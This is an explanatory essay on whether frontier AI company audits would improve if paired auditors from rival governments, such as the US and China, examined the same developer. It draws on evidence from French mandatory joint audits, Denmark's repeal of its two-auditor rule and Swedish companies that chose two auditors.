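# Would paired auditors from rival jurisdictions improve frontier AI audits?

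## Joint audits, AI audits and the question of pairing rivals

In an audit, an outsider checks an organisation's claims against evidence and tells other people whether they can rely on them. In a paired audit, which has been proposed for AI companies, two auditors who answer to rival governments would examine the same company. For example, an American auditor and a Chinese auditor would both examine one developer of advanced AI models. No such audit appears to have taken place. The nearest evidence comes from company accounts in France, where the law has required two auditors since 1966; from nuclear inspection, where rivals already inspect each other; and from the outside evaluators who now work inside some AI companies.

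If American and Chinese auditors jointly audit an American company, the Chinese auditor might catch an error that the American auditor missed or chose not to report. Officials in Beijing have little reason to take an American auditor's word about an American company, so the Chinese auditor might also make a clean result believable to them, even if it finds nothing new.

A second auditor would add another set of fees and take up more of the company's staff time. The Chinese auditor would see secrets that its government would like to have. Each auditor might do less work and rely on the other's, which economists call free-riding. An auditor whose government gains when an American company is embarrassed also has a motive to report faults that don't exist.

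### Four ways to use two auditors

Most of what is known about using two auditors comes from audits of company accounts. In these audits, an auditor gathers evidence, such as contracts and bank records, and gives an opinion on whether the accounts follow the accounting rules in all important respects. South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, says in its *Guide for Registered Auditors* (2020) that the aim is to give people who use the accounts more confidence in them.

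Suppose an AI company, Pellworth, pays a builder $200 million for a data centre, and the builder spends $200 million on Pellworth subscriptions that it has no use for. Each payment has a contract and a bank record behind it, but Pellworth's income looks $200 million larger than what real customers paid.

In a joint audit, two independent firms would audit Pellworth together. According to *Joint Audit*, a review of the research by Ratzinger-Sakel, Audousset-Coulier and colleagues (2013), the firms coordinate their planning, share the work, review each other's results, and sign a single report for which both are liable. One firm might check the subscriptions and the other the data centres. The mutual review then gives them a chance to catch the error, because the firm that checked the subscriptions also reads the data-centre file and sees the builder's name a second time. Under IRBA's guidance,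 each firm should read the other's working papers and can ask for further tests. If the other firm cannot or will not run them, the firm that asked should run them itself. IFAC, the international federation of accountants, estimates that joint audits occur in as many as 55 jurisdictions.

A split audit has no such review. One firm examines Pellworth's subscriptions, the other examines its data centres, and nobody examines the whole. Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues call it a "dual audit" when each firm issues its own opinion on its own set of figures. Both opinions could be correct and still give a wrong picture of Pellworth as a whole. Subcontracting can look similar from outside, but in that case one firm hires another for part of the work and is solely responsible for all of it. IRBA calls this a shared audit and warns against confusing it with a joint one.

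The two firms could instead each do the entire job, which Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues call a double audit. Either firm might then notice the builder, and a difference between their results would show readers that something needs explaining. This would cost roughly as much as two audits.

A cheaper arrangement is for one firm to do the audit and another to review it afterwards. The reviewer reads the first firm's files and judges whether its tests were good enough. It does not go back to Pellworth for new evidence, so a contract that Pellworth hid from the auditor stays hidden from the reviewer too. Britain's competition authority wanted both joint audits and peer reviews. The *Government Response* to its market study discusses compulsory joint audits for the 350 largest companies on the London exchange and peer reviews of audits for companies outside that scheme.

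Pairing determines whom the two auditors answer to but not how they divide the work, so a paired audit of Pellworth could take any of the four forms. If an American auditor tested the models while a Chinese auditor checked the data centres, the audit would be both paired and split, and it would have the gap between the two auditors' work that split audits always have.

### What makes an audit good, and how researchers measure it

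The economist Linda DeAngelo gave the definition of audit quality that researchers cite most. In her 1981 account, which Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng (2021), in *Measuring Audit Quality*, quote, it is the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. As a formula:

audit quality = P(the auditor finds the error) × P(the auditor reports it, once found)

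An auditor who finds eight in ten serious errors and reports half of those scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, the same as an auditor who finds four in ten and reports them all. The first needs independence, meaning the freedom to report against the interests of whoever chooses it, pays it or gives it orders, while the second needs more skill or better access. A rival auditor could plausibly change both the share of errors found and the share reported, and not necessarily in the same direction.

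A board member of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator, acknowledges in the speech *In the Arena* that no definition of audit quality is universally accepted. Investors may care whether they can trust the accounts, while auditors may care more about applying the standards consistently. DeAngelo's definition suits the question of pairing because it separates finding a problem from reporting it.

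Outsiders cannot observe either probability, and nobody has a list of the errors that auditors missed. Researchers therefore use indirect measures, and the studies of joint audits rely heavily on a few of them.

Abnormal accruals are the most common measure of audit quality. An accrual is a part of profit that has not yet turned into cash. For example, if a company books a sale in December and the customer pays in March, December's profit contains an accrual. Researchers estimate how large a company's accruals should be from its ordinary business and treat the remainder as abnormal. A large remainder suggests that managers manipulated the profit and the auditor allowed it. Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues note that the models behind these estimates have limited power to detect manipulation.

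Rajgopal and colleagues tested this using 141 enforcement cases from the US Securities and Exchange Commission and 153 investor lawsuits, all of which accused auditors of specific failings. The comparison group was companies whose managers were accused but whose auditors were not. They then checked which of 14 common measures were associated with the six most frequent accusations. Restatements, in which a company withdraws and corrects accounts it has already published, were associated with all six. Abnormal accruals, which they checked separately, were associated with none. The test is imperfect because it relies on accusations, and nearly all the cases ended in settlements. Still, it suggests that studies comparing abnormal accruals at companies with one auditor and companies with two show less than they seem to, whether or not they find a difference.

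A going-concern warning is an auditor's statement that the company may not survive. Managers dislike these warnings, so Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues treat an auditor's willingness to give one as a sign of independence. Rajgopal and colleagues assumed the opposite, that warnings are associated with poor audits. In their data, about 3 percent of the companies with accused auditors had received a warning, compared with 5 percent of the comparison group, which does not support their assumption. The measure is also of little use in small countries, where warnings are rare. None of the joint-audit studies in the 2013 review used it.

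Another sign of trouble is a profit that just reaches a target, such as one barely above zero, because the company may have adjusted its figures to get there. Aobdia's *Do Practitioner Assessments Agree with Academic Proxies for Audit Quality?* used confidential inspections of individual audits, some by the PCAOB and some by the audit firms themselves, and found that this sign was linked to deficient audits in both sets. Rajgopal and colleagues found the reverse in their lawsuits and enforcement cases: companies with small profits were less likely to have an accused auditor. They suggest that auditors take more care with weak companies for fear of being sued. Their definition was looser, covering any company with a return on assets below 3 percent, which may explain part of the conflict.

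More basically, a high fee is ambiguous. It can mean that the auditor worked more hours, charged extra for the risk of a lawsuit, or grew too close to a valued client. Fees also have to serve as the measure of an audit's cost because audit firms do not publish their hours, even though some firms do extra work without charging for it.

Of the 15 measures that Aobdia compared with the inspections, only three matched both kinds of inspection result: restatements, profits that just reach zero, and fees. Seven matched one kind and five matched neither. Restatements have the best record in both studies, but they miss errors that nobody finds. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, conclude from the rate of material restatements that US audit quality seems to have reached historically high levels. But any measure based on published accounts mixes the company's honesty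 with the auditor's diligence. Aobdia points out that inspecting the auditor's own work avoids this problem.

### What an AI audit examines

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account so far of what an audit of an AI company should be. It defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best in existence. In a frontier AI audit, a third party checks a leading developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have access to non-public information, so testing a public chatbot from outside does not qualify.

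At Pellworth, the auditors might test whether the models help with cyberattacks or deceive their users, and check who could steal the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. They might examine models that only Pellworth's staff use, which can have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the public product. They might count the company's chips and ask what each cluster was doing, in order to find any undisclosed training runs. They might also read the minutes of the meeting that approved a release and interview the people who objected.

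Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should assess the company as a whole, because a company can be unsafe even when its parts are sound. One of their examples is a developer with a well-guarded public service and poorly guarded weights. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the service's safeguards. This is a reason against dividing an AI audit between rivals who will not show each other their findings.

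Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance. A basic audit takes a few weeks to a few months and might cost $300,000 to $600,000. The next level takes months and costs perhaps $1 million or more. The top two need continuous access and could cost several million dollars a year. Only these two would normally involve more than one independent auditor, and the highest is meant to work even if the company is actively cheating. Brundage and colleagues connect the highest level to a possible US–China agreement on safety standards and say it may require auditors from more than one jurisdiction. In January 2026 they judged that level not yet feasible. Money is probably not the obstacle for a frontier developer, because even double these sums would be small next to what it spends on computing.

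AI audits differ from financial audits mainly in that they lack a common standard. Two accountants who disagree about whether Pellworth may count the builder's subscriptions as income can consult the same rulebook, but AI auditors mostly have no such rulebook. Brundage and colleagues report that organisations differ on what makes a capability dangerous and how much risk is acceptable, and that the criteria for passing or failing are often implicit. Companies' own claims are frequently too vague to verify. An American and a Chinese auditor could run the same tests on the same model, get the same numbers and reach opposite verdicts, and an outsider would have no way to tell whether they disagreed honestly or for political reasons. Without agreed rules, audit quality also can't be measured by restatements, the best measure available for financial audits, because a restatement corrects accounts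 that broke the rules.

### Four choices in the design

A paired audit could work very differently depending on four decisions, and the people who set up existing double audits and rival inspections made those decisions differently.

Companies normally choose and pay their own financial auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to please them. Adding a second auditor does not necessarily remove that incentive. Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues describe a theoretical model by Deng and co-authors in which the two firms compete to please the client, who shops between them for the more lenient opinion. For the upper levels of their scheme, Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the company to pay. If governments appoint the auditors, influence over them passes from the company to the governments. Brundage and colleagues ask for auditors free of both commercial and political influence.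 A paired audit deliberately gives up freedom from political influence, in the hope that the two opposed influences will check each other.

The auditors can share the work or duplicate it. Sharing is cheaper but encourages free-riding. It also requires each side to rely on tests run by a rival, and distrust of those tests is the reason for pairing auditors. With duplication, neither side has to rely on the other's tests, but two teams get access to every sensitive system. Brundage and colleagues choose duplication for their highest audit level, with several teams that share no dependencies.

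It also matters whether one auditor can publish alone. A joint audit ends in one report with two signatures, so each auditor holds something close to a veto. Under IRBA's guidance, joint auditors who cannot settle a serious disagreement should consider withdrawing, and must tell the company's management or board what they concluded. South Africa has a different rule for unlawful conduct. If only one auditor believes that a reportable irregularity has occurred, that auditor must still report it to the regulator, and the other should get a copy. If the auditors came from rival governments, a veto would let either side suppress a finding, while a free right to publish would make it easy to publish a false accusation.

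The last decision is what each auditor may tell its own government. Brundage and colleagues would give the public a redacted report and send the full one to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. This is awkward when the regulator belongs to a rival government. If the Chinese auditor discovers a way to steal Pellworth's weights, a full report would give Beijing the method, but if the report says only that security is inadequate, Beijing must take the details on trust. Existing law already restricts the choice. Chinese rules require companies to keep "important data" inside the country unless it passes a security assessment and officials approve its transfer. American export controls and reviews of foreign investment can block foreign access to American AI technology.

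## France: two auditors required by law since 1966

In July 1966 France began requiring companies that raised money from the public to appoint two auditors. The law's main aim, according to H3C's *Le co-commissariat aux comptes* (2022), was to improve financial information by strengthening the auditors' role. H3C was the French audit regulator until H2A replaced it in January 2024 (H2A, *Rapport annuel 2024*). Later laws extended the rule to companies that publish consolidated accounts (one set of accounts for a whole group) and to banks, investment firms and political parties above certain sizes.

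Requiring two auditors did not by itself guarantee two independent examinations. H3C's *Mandatory joint audits in France and Denmark* describes how France had to keep fixing its rules as large audit firms grew. France did not ban companies from choosing two auditors from the same firm until 1993. In 2007 it adopted NEP 100, a professional standard that requires the two auditors to divide the work evenly and review each other's results. Denmark never set a minimum share of the work for the second auditor, and it dropped its two-auditor rule in 2005.

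### How two French firms do one audit

The two firms must have no managers in common, no financial ties and no shared network. Each must also tell the other about any further services it offers the client.

Suppose Pellworth were a French company whose audit takes 10,000 hours. Each of its two audit firms would first study the company on its own, list the risks it sees, and decide how large an error would have to be to mislead a reader of the accounts. Then the firms would compare their lists and agree on which tests to run. If only one of them had noticed that Pellworth's builder was also a large customer, the other would find out before they divided the work. A paired audit could copy this stage fairly easily, because it takes little work to do twice and neither side has to trust the other's tests.

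The firms then divide the tests. H3C's *Foire aux questions sur l'exercice du co-commissariat aux comptes* (2022) explains what counts as a balanced division. A split of 9,000 hours to 1,000 is always unbalanced. A split of 7,000 to 3,000 may be acceptable, depending on who does which tasks and how experienced they are, and even an equal split is not automatically balanced. One firm cannot do nearly all the testing while the other only reviews it. The firms must also swap some of the work during their term, which normally lasts six years. Otherwise, H3C points out, each firm would always test the same parts of the accounts and only review the other's work.

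In the cross-review, each firm judges whether the other's evidence supports its conclusions. The reviewer has to examine the working papers, record what it examined, and arrange more tests if it is not convinced. Regular conversations and a seat at the final meeting with managers are not enough. H3C says the firms must therefore give each other unlimited access to their files, a duty it bases on *confraternité*, the courtesy that members of one profession owe each other. Unlimited access is probably the hardest part of the French system to copy in a paired audit, because the Chinese auditor would be entitled to read everything in the American auditor's file.

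Both firms sign one report. *NEP-100. Audit des comptes réalisé par plusieurs commissaires aux comptes* (2023), the current standard as published by the national auditors' body, CNCC, requires the report to mention any disagreement between them. According to H3C's guide, each auditor then gives its own opinion in the report. Neither firm has to withdraw or compromise, and neither can veto the other's finding. Rival auditors could use the same rule. It would not prevent a false accusation, but readers would also see the other auditor's contrary opinion.

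French courts hold each auditor responsible for its own faults. But the law presumes that the two agree unless their report states a disagreement, so a court may find that both made the same mistake. If both mistakes contributed to a loss, the victim can claim the whole sum from either firm, which can then recover the other's share. Each firm therefore has a financial reason to read the other's file carefully. An inspector employed by a foreign government might not have that reason, because the inspector would be much harder to sue.

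Inspectors had prioritized the sharing of work for about 15 years when H3C published its comparison with Denmark. They check that the firms planned together, divided the work fairly and documented the cross-review. H3C concludes that the vast majority of joint audits are now balanced and effective. That may be right, but H3C was assessing a system it wanted other countries to adopt. When it announced its 2022 guides, it supported extending the French model across Europe. Its successor, H2A, still enforces the standard, and the guide it published for its sanctions commission (H2A, 2026) has a section on joint audits and cross-review.

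### Profits and accruals at large French companies

If the second auditor catches errors the first misses, French accounts should look cleaner than those of similar companies elsewhere. Garcia-Blandon, Castillo-Merino and colleagues (2021), in *Mandatory Joint Audit and Audit Quality*, tested this on companies in the S&P Europe 350, an index of large European companies. Excluding financial companies and incomplete records, they had 2,013 company-years from 2009 to 2016. Of these, 282 were French and the rest came from 15 countries without the French rule.

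Their main measure was abnormal accruals in working capital, which is roughly what customers owe a company, plus its stock, minus what it owes suppliers. The formula assumes that working capital grows in line with sales:

abnormal accruals = (working capital this year − working capital last year × sales this year ÷ sales last year) ÷ total assets

For example, a company has €20 million of working capital on sales of €100 million, and its sales rise to €110 million. The formula predicts working capital of €22 million. If the company reports €27 million, then €5 million is abnormal. Dividing that by total assets of €200 million gives a score of 0.025. The main comparison ignores whether the score is positive or negative, because an unexplained shortfall is as suspicious as an unexplained surplus.

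The average score was 0.020 in France and 0.026 elsewhere. Some of this gap came from differences in size, debt, profitability and other factors. After adjusting for them, Garcia-Blandon and colleagues estimated that French accruals were 0.0047 lower, a difference that could be due to chance, and concluded that quality was similar. But the estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95 percent range from about 0.011 lower to 0.001 higher. French accruals could be two-fifths below the average of 0.026 elsewhere, and the study might still not have detected the difference.

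The second measure, profits that just reach a target, went against the French system. Garcia-Blandon and colleagues counted how often a company's profit beat last year's by 2 percent or less. The odds were 2.4 times as high for French companies. If 10 in 100 comparable foreign companies reported such a result, about 21 in 100 French ones would. Thresholds of 1 and 3 percent gave similar results, and so did comparisons with narrower groups of countries:

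| French companies compared with | Difference in abnormal accruals | Odds of just beating last year's profit |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 other countries | −0.0047 (could be chance) | 2.4 times as high |
| The same, without Britain and Ireland | −0.0076 (significant at the 5 percent level) | 2.3 times as high |
| Six countries with French-style civil law | −0.0038 (could be chance) | 2.1 times as high |

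So the two measures give opposite results, and neither measure is strong. Abnormal accruals did poorly in Rajgopal and colleagues' test, and Aobdia's inspections supported a profit of zero as the target, not last year's profit.

Slower growth could also explain the result on profits. Sales at the French companies grew by 3.4 percent a year on average, compared with 5.1 percent elsewhere, and the French companies earned less on their assets. Companies that grow slowly will often report small increases in profit without adjusting their figures. Garcia-Blandon and colleagues controlled for size, market value, age and bankruptcy risk, but not for growth.

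The sample also weakens both measures, because it includes only companies that were in the index in September 2017, followed back to 2009. It would leave out a company that collapsed in a scandal in 2012, although a second auditor would matter most at such companies.

### What the second auditor costs

Joint audits cost more partly because the two firms have to plan together and review each other's files. André and co-authors, whose study is summarised in The CFO's *Joint audits*, suggest that both firms may also charge for the risk of being held accountable for irregularities that emerge later.

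André and co-authors compared 210 French, 142 Italian and 279 British companies, using data from 2007 to 2011. French fees were significantly higher after adjustments for the client, the auditor and the type of work, even though one would expect the highest fees in Britain, where investors have stronger legal protection. Abnormal accruals, a measure of audit quality, did not differ significantly, so the study found no sign that the higher fees bought better audits.

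Estimates of the extra cost range from no significant difference to increases of more than 25 percent, according to *Shared and joint audits* by ICAEW, the English accountants' institute. Audit Analytics' *Implications of the CMA's Call for a Joint Audit* found that among European companies with revenue above €20.4 billion, an audit cost about €492 per €1 million of revenue whether one firm did it or two. That comparison did not adjust for differences between the companies other than revenue. At that rate, a company with revenue of €25 billion pays about €12.3 million for its audit, and a 25 percent increase would add about €3 million.

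Biswas, Lont and colleagues (2026), in *Mandated joint audits*, interpret the higher French fees more favourably, as payment for extra effort. In a large sample of European companies, they found that the higher fees were associated with lower audit risk, the chance that an auditor approves accounts containing a serious error. Going-concern warnings, which they used as a sign of quality, also supported the case for joint audits.

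This is the most encouraging of the French comparisons, but going-concern warnings are a disputed measure, and their number also depends on how many companies are in trouble. Garcia-Blandon and colleagues also cite work by Hoos and co-authors suggesting, on theoretical grounds, that joint auditors may be less willing to give such warnings.

The fees themselves are hard to interpret. Gerakos and Syverson (2017), in *Audit firms face downward-sloping demand curves*, explain why with the example of lawsuits. A client that is likely to be sued costs more to audit, because the auditor might be sued too. The same client also wants a good audit more and will pay more for it. In their simple model, the effect of lawsuit risk on the fee is

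(b + d) ÷ 2

where b is how much the risk raises the auditor's cost and d is how much it raises the client's demand. If a researcher finds an effect of 3, then b could be 6 and d zero, or the reverse. The same problem arises with French fees. They may be higher because two firms work more hours, or because French companies differ in what they want from an audit and what they will pay for it.

### What clients would pay to avoid the rule

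To get around this problem, Guo, Koch and Zhu (2017), in *Joint audit, audit market structure, and consumer surplus*, estimated French companies' preferences from the auditors they chose. They then calculated what British companies with the same preferences would do if Britain required joint audits.

They treated each of the Big Four (the four largest international firms) and two medium-sized firms as a separate option, and all the small firms together as a seventh. A client could choose two different options, which gives 21 possible pairs, or two small firms, which brings the total to 22. Each of the 1,121 clients in the data chose one of these pairs.

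The model gives each pair a score for each client. The score depends on the auditors' general appeal, how well they suit that client, and their fee. The chance that a client picks a pair is

P(pair) = e^(score of that pair) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all pairs

With only three pairs, scored 2, 1 and 0, the chances of a client choosing each would be about 67, 24 and 9 percent. The researchers can see the choices but not the scores, so they search for the weights on appeal, fit and fee that make those choices most likely. The weight on the fee measures how much a client dislikes paying more, so they can use it to convert a fall in the score into money.

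Guo and colleagues then compared British clients under the existing system with the same clients under a joint-audit rule. They calculated a "substantial" loss of consumer surplus, which here means the total that clients would pay to avoid the rule. Clients lose because they can no longer give all the work to the firm they like best, but they recover part of the loss by choosing two firms that complement each other.

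Small audit firms gained market share in these calculations, but only if the rule did not require an equal split. The likely reason is again that clients prefer one favourite firm. A client that can choose the split can give its favourite most of the work and a small firm the rest. An equal split gives the second firm half the audit, and a large client will probably want another large firm for that. Strict rules on sharing therefore prevent a token second auditor, but they also favour the firms that already dominate. French law does not require a smaller firm in the pair, and 52 percent of the French companies in Garcia-Blandon and colleagues' sample used two of the Big Four.

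The calculated loss does not show that joint audits are bad policy. As Gerakos and Syverson note, consumer surplus leaves out the auditors' profits and any effect on people outside the market. Those people include investors who rely on the accounts. If managers would pay to avoid a second auditor because it might catch them, the amount they would pay counts as a loss in the model, even though the second auditor would make investors better off. An AI company's dislike of a foreign auditor for being thorough would also count as a loss. The calculation also assumes that British companies want what French companies want, even though the two have operated under different rules for decades.

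### Separating the rule from the country

France differs from its neighbours in its courts, company law, shareholders and growth, as well as in the number of auditors. In André and co-authors' data, average abnormal accruals were 0.051 in Britain, 0.057 in France and 0.069 in Italy. Britain and Italy each used one auditor, yet they differed more from each other than either did from France.

Garcia-Blandon and colleagues tried to deal with this in two ways. First, they matched French companies with foreign ones of similar size, debt and profitability, and the difference in accruals could still be due to chance. However, the matched French companies still operate under French law. Second, they compared France with Belgium, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Portugal and Spain, whose legal systems have French origins. This comparison accounts better for legal differences and is the most convincing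 of the comparisons with France, though with 661 company-years it is less precise than the full sample.

Even that comparison cannot separate the rule's effect from the effects of anything else that was constant about France, because every French company in the sample was under the rule for all eight years. Adding more French companies would not solve this. IFAC calls the evidence on joint audits inconclusive on quality, cost and market concentration. The French studies are inconclusive too. Fees are probably somewhat higher under joint audits, and the effect on quality could be positive, negative or close to zero. A better test would follow the same companies before and after their country changed the rule, which Denmark's repeal makes possible.

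## Denmark and Sweden: when the second auditor is optional

From 1930 to 2004, Denmark required listed and state-owned companies to have two independent auditors. Since 2005 the second auditor has been optional, so researchers can compare companies that dropped it with companies that kept both. Sweden required two auditors only for banks and insurers, but enough other companies voluntarily hire two firms for researchers to study them.

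### How the Danish rule wore out

Because the Danish rule set no minimum share of the work, many second auditors did little. Thinggaard and Kiertzner (2006) studied audits from 2002 and found that one firm did at least 80 percent of the audit in half of the companies, according to *Effects of and experiences with joint audit*, a review for the Dutch finance ministry (Dijkgraaf, Hoogstins and Maasland, 2021).

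In the extreme case, one firm did the entire audit while the other, which the Danes called a "lunch auditor", went to a few meetings, read the audit plan and the summary, and signed the report. H3C takes the term from a history of the French and Danish rules by Jemaa, Jeppesen and M'hirsi (2023). Lunch auditors were apparently not widespread, but people came to associate the name with joint audits in general.

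Jemaa and co-authors trace the decline to the large audit networks, which grew quickly in both countries in the 1980s and tried to get around the two-auditor rules. In France, some companies appointed two auditors from the same network. Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues describe a 1993 report that found such pairs at about 20 of the 100 largest French companies, and a ban followed that year. Local Danish firms argued against the networks but never got a binding rule, only a 1995 note recommending that both auditors take part in every phase of the audit.

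In 2001, after a major scandal at a listed company, the Danish parliament voted to end the two-auditor requirement. The bill's stated reason was that two auditors cost too much. A single auditor was also assumed to get a better view of the company as a whole. Both arguments make sense if the second firm does a fifth of the work or less, because the company then pays for coordination but gets little checking.

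A paired audit could weaken in the same way. If the rules required Pellworth to have a Chinese auditor but did not say what that auditor must examine, Pellworth could offer only a few meetings and a summary. The Chinese auditor would probably complain more loudly than a small Danish firm afraid of losing a client, but it could not point to a rule entitling it to more.

### A lasting saving or a first-year discount

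Danish companies quickly dropped the second auditor. H3C reports that 68 percent of listed companies had a single auditor in 2005, 78 percent in 2006, 82 percent in 2007 and 98 percent in 2019.

The repeal is in some ways a better test than comparing France with its neighbours, because the companies, courts and investors stayed mostly the same. But listed companies across the EU had to adopt international accounting standards in the same year, which changed both the auditors' work and the profits companies reported. Companies also chose whether to drop an auditor, and those that kept two may have differed from the rest.

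The longest study, published by Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen in 2017, compared audits by two firms with audits by one at listed Danish companies outside the financial sector from 2002 to 2010. To separate the effect of the repeal from that of the new accounting standards, they also analysed companies that had adopted the standards separately from those that had not. According to Dijkgraaf and colleagues' summary, companies with two auditors paid about 10 to 25 percent more. The difference appeared in the first two years after the repeal and faded after three.

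The difference may have faded because single auditors raised their prices again or because the remaining pairs became more efficient. There may also have been too few pairs left to detect a difference, because 95 percent of the companies had switched to one auditor by the end of 2010.

The result also seems to depend on the method. *Struggle Over Joint Audit*, an earlier paper by the same team (Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen, 2013), covered the same country and years but found no significant link between joint audits and fees, whether it counted audit fees alone or everything the company paid its auditors.

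Holm and Thinggaard (2014), in *Leaving a joint audit system*, used data from 2005 and 2006 to study the switch from two auditors to one. Companies that switched paid less, but only in the first year, and only if one of their two auditors had already dominated the audit. Holm and Thinggaard argue that auditors had more bargaining power at those companies and more reason to offer a low initial fee. They doubt that the discounts reflect lasting gains in efficiency.

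The total cost depends heavily on whether the discount for using one auditor lasts. Suppose a company pays its two auditors a combined €1 million a year, and one offers to do the whole audit for €850,000. Dropping the other auditor would save the company €750,000 over five years if that price lasts, but only €150,000 if the fee returns to €1 million in the second year.

The discount's link to a dominant auditor is less certain than the discount itself. Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues describe a 2011 draft of this work in which the discount came mainly from companies where both auditors did a significant share of the work, the opposite of the published finding. Denmark has few listed companies, so a pattern within a small group of them can easily change with the choice of statistical model.

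A third study by the same two researchers, published in 2016, covers 2005 to 2008. According to Dijkgraaf and colleagues, it found no general difference in fees between audits by two firms and audits by one big firm. Fees were higher only when a big firm worked with a small one that received less than a quarter of the total fee. So the Danish evidence doesn't show that dropping the second auditor saves money in the long run, and much of what companies did save may have come from introductory discounts.

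### Quality after the repeal

Lesage and co-authors found no significant association between joint audits and abnormal accruals in Danish companies' accounts. They got the same result when they checked how often profits just reached a target. If second auditors had been catching errors, the accounts should have become worse when most companies dropped their second auditors.

Holm and Thinggaard (2018), in *From joint to single audits*, compared audits by one Big Four firm, by two Big Four firms, and by a Big Four firm with a smaller one. They found no evidence that quality, measured by abnormal accruals in the year of the repeal and the next two years, differed between one Big Four firm and either kind of pair. Most of the finance chiefs they surveyed also thought that one Big Four firm gave the same quality as either pair.

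The survey adds little evidence because finance chiefs prepare the figures that auditors check. They are badly placed to know which of their own mistakes an auditor missed, and some would rather not have a stricter auditor. The accruals results deserve only somewhat more weight, because that measure performed poorly when Rajgopal and colleagues compared it with accusations against auditors.

I would put even more weight on what Denmark actually repealed.

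In half of the companies in the 2002 data, the less active firm did a fifth of the audit or less. Removing that firm would barely change the accounts, even if a second auditor who did half the work would be valuable. The Danish studies are therefore fairly good evidence that a token second auditor adds little, but weak evidence about the balanced audits that French rules require.

### Swedish companies that chose two auditors

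The most favourable result in the older research comes from Sweden. Zerni and co-authors (2012) studied listed and privately held Swedish companies from 2001 to 2007, comparing those that had chosen two audit firms with those that had one. Companies with two auditors had lower abnormal accruals and more conservative earnings, meaning they reported bad news sooner and waited for firmer evidence before reporting good news. They also had better credit ratings and a lower forecast risk of insolvency in the next year, which Zerni and co-authors used as signs of how much outsiders trusted the audit.

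The credit measures are hard to accept as evidence about auditors, because a company with steady customers and little debt will get a good rating whoever audits it. The result on conservative earnings is also weak, because among listed companies the difference between two auditors and a single Big Four firm could be due to chance.

Companies with two auditors paid the highest fees, followed by those with one Big Four firm and then those with one smaller firm. Zerni and co-authors suggest that clients paid more because they expected a better audit. But Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues cite a study by Ittonen and Peni, with data from Denmark, Finland and Sweden, in which voluntary joint audits were associated with lower fees. They suspect the results conflict because of differences in which companies choose two auditors and which auditors those companies pick.

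In earlier work, Zerni and co-authors found that Swedish companies were more likely to choose joint audits when board members owned shares and when there was a strong minority owner. These owners have good reason to watch the managers closely because their own money is at stake, so they might keep the accounts honest even with one auditor.

### Why careful companies make the second auditor look good

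Suppose there are 100 careful companies and 100 careless ones. Serious errors occur in the accounts of 5 percent of the careful companies and 25 percent of the careless ones. Suppose also that a second auditor has no effect, but 80 of the careful companies and only 20 of the careless ones hire one.

| | Careful companies | Careless companies | Companies with serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two auditors | 80 | 20 | 4 + 5 = 9 in 100 |
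| One auditor | 20 | 80 | 1 + 20 = 21 in 100 |

Because of the selection problem, companies with two auditors have fewer than half as many errors, even though the second auditor did nothing. If a government responded to these figures by making every company hire a second auditor, the error rate in the bottom row would stay at 21 percent.

Zerni and co-authors tried to correct for this by matching. They estimated how likely each company was to choose two auditors, based on its observable characteristics. Then they paired each company that had two auditors with one that had a single Big Four auditor but had been about as likely to choose two. If two companies each had a 30 percent chance of choosing a joint audit and only one chose it, the difference between their accounts is more plausibly due to the auditors. The favourable results remained after matching.

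Matching works only as well as the characteristics researchers match on. In the example, comparing careful companies with each other would give 5 percent in both groups, and the false benefit would disappear. But company databases don't record carefulness. Researchers who match on size instead will still find 9 percent against 21 percent if careful companies are no larger than careless ones.

Zerni and co-authors could match only the privately held companies, because Sweden has too few listed ones to find close matches. The fee data came only from listed companies, for which they used a model that compares each company with itself over time. This removes any difference between companies that stays constant, but not changes that happen together. For example, a company that makes a large acquisition may hire a second auditor and pay higher fees in the same year because its accounts have become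 more complicated.

The benefit, if it is real, may also not require a second firm. *Benefits and Costs of Appointing Joint Audit Engagement Partners* examined audits in which two partners from the same firm were jointly responsible. Two partners in the same office made the audit more effective, and clients did not appear to pay more. That would be a cheaper way to have a second auditor check Pellworth's accounts, but it would not persuade officials in Beijing, who would see two Americans from the same firm.

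### What volunteers can prove

If paired audits ever happen, the first AI companies to accept them will probably be volunteers. One successful audit would prove that the arrangement is possible. The volunteers' experience could also show what a paired audit costs, how long it takes, whether the two auditors can agree on tests, and whether the company is satisfied that its secrets are protected.

It would not show how much a rule for all companies would achieve, and it could overstate or understate the effect. A second auditor may find the most errors at the companies that least want one. Suppose that, at the same 200 companies, a second auditor now prevents half of all serious errors. Errors fall from 9 to 4.5 among the 100 volunteers. Among the 100 that refused, a compulsory second auditor would cut them from 21 to 10.5, more than twice the benefit.

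That calculation assumes the second auditor works equally well everywhere, which is doubtful. A company that chooses to have a second auditor opens its files, but a company forced to have one may give as little access as the rules allow, and Denmark shows that this can be very little.

Academic experts whom Dijkgraaf and colleagues consulted pointed out that a sound company could volunteer to pay for a joint audit to signal its quality, if joint audits really are better. Similarly, Pellworth might invite a Chinese auditor because it has nothing to hide, and officials in Beijing could learn something from the invitation before any test began. They would learn less from a refusal, because Pellworth might refuse if its models are unsafe, but it might equally fear for its trade secrets or be unable to get an export licence. A compulsory rule would remove the signal, because safe and unsafe companies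 would have the same two auditors.

Custom also affects what a company signals by keeping or dropping its second auditor. Dijkgraaf and colleagues interviewed only a few French clients, most of whom said they would keep two auditors even if the law let them drop one, because a single auditor would be hard to explain to investors. Danish companies showed no such worry once most of their peers had switched to one auditor.

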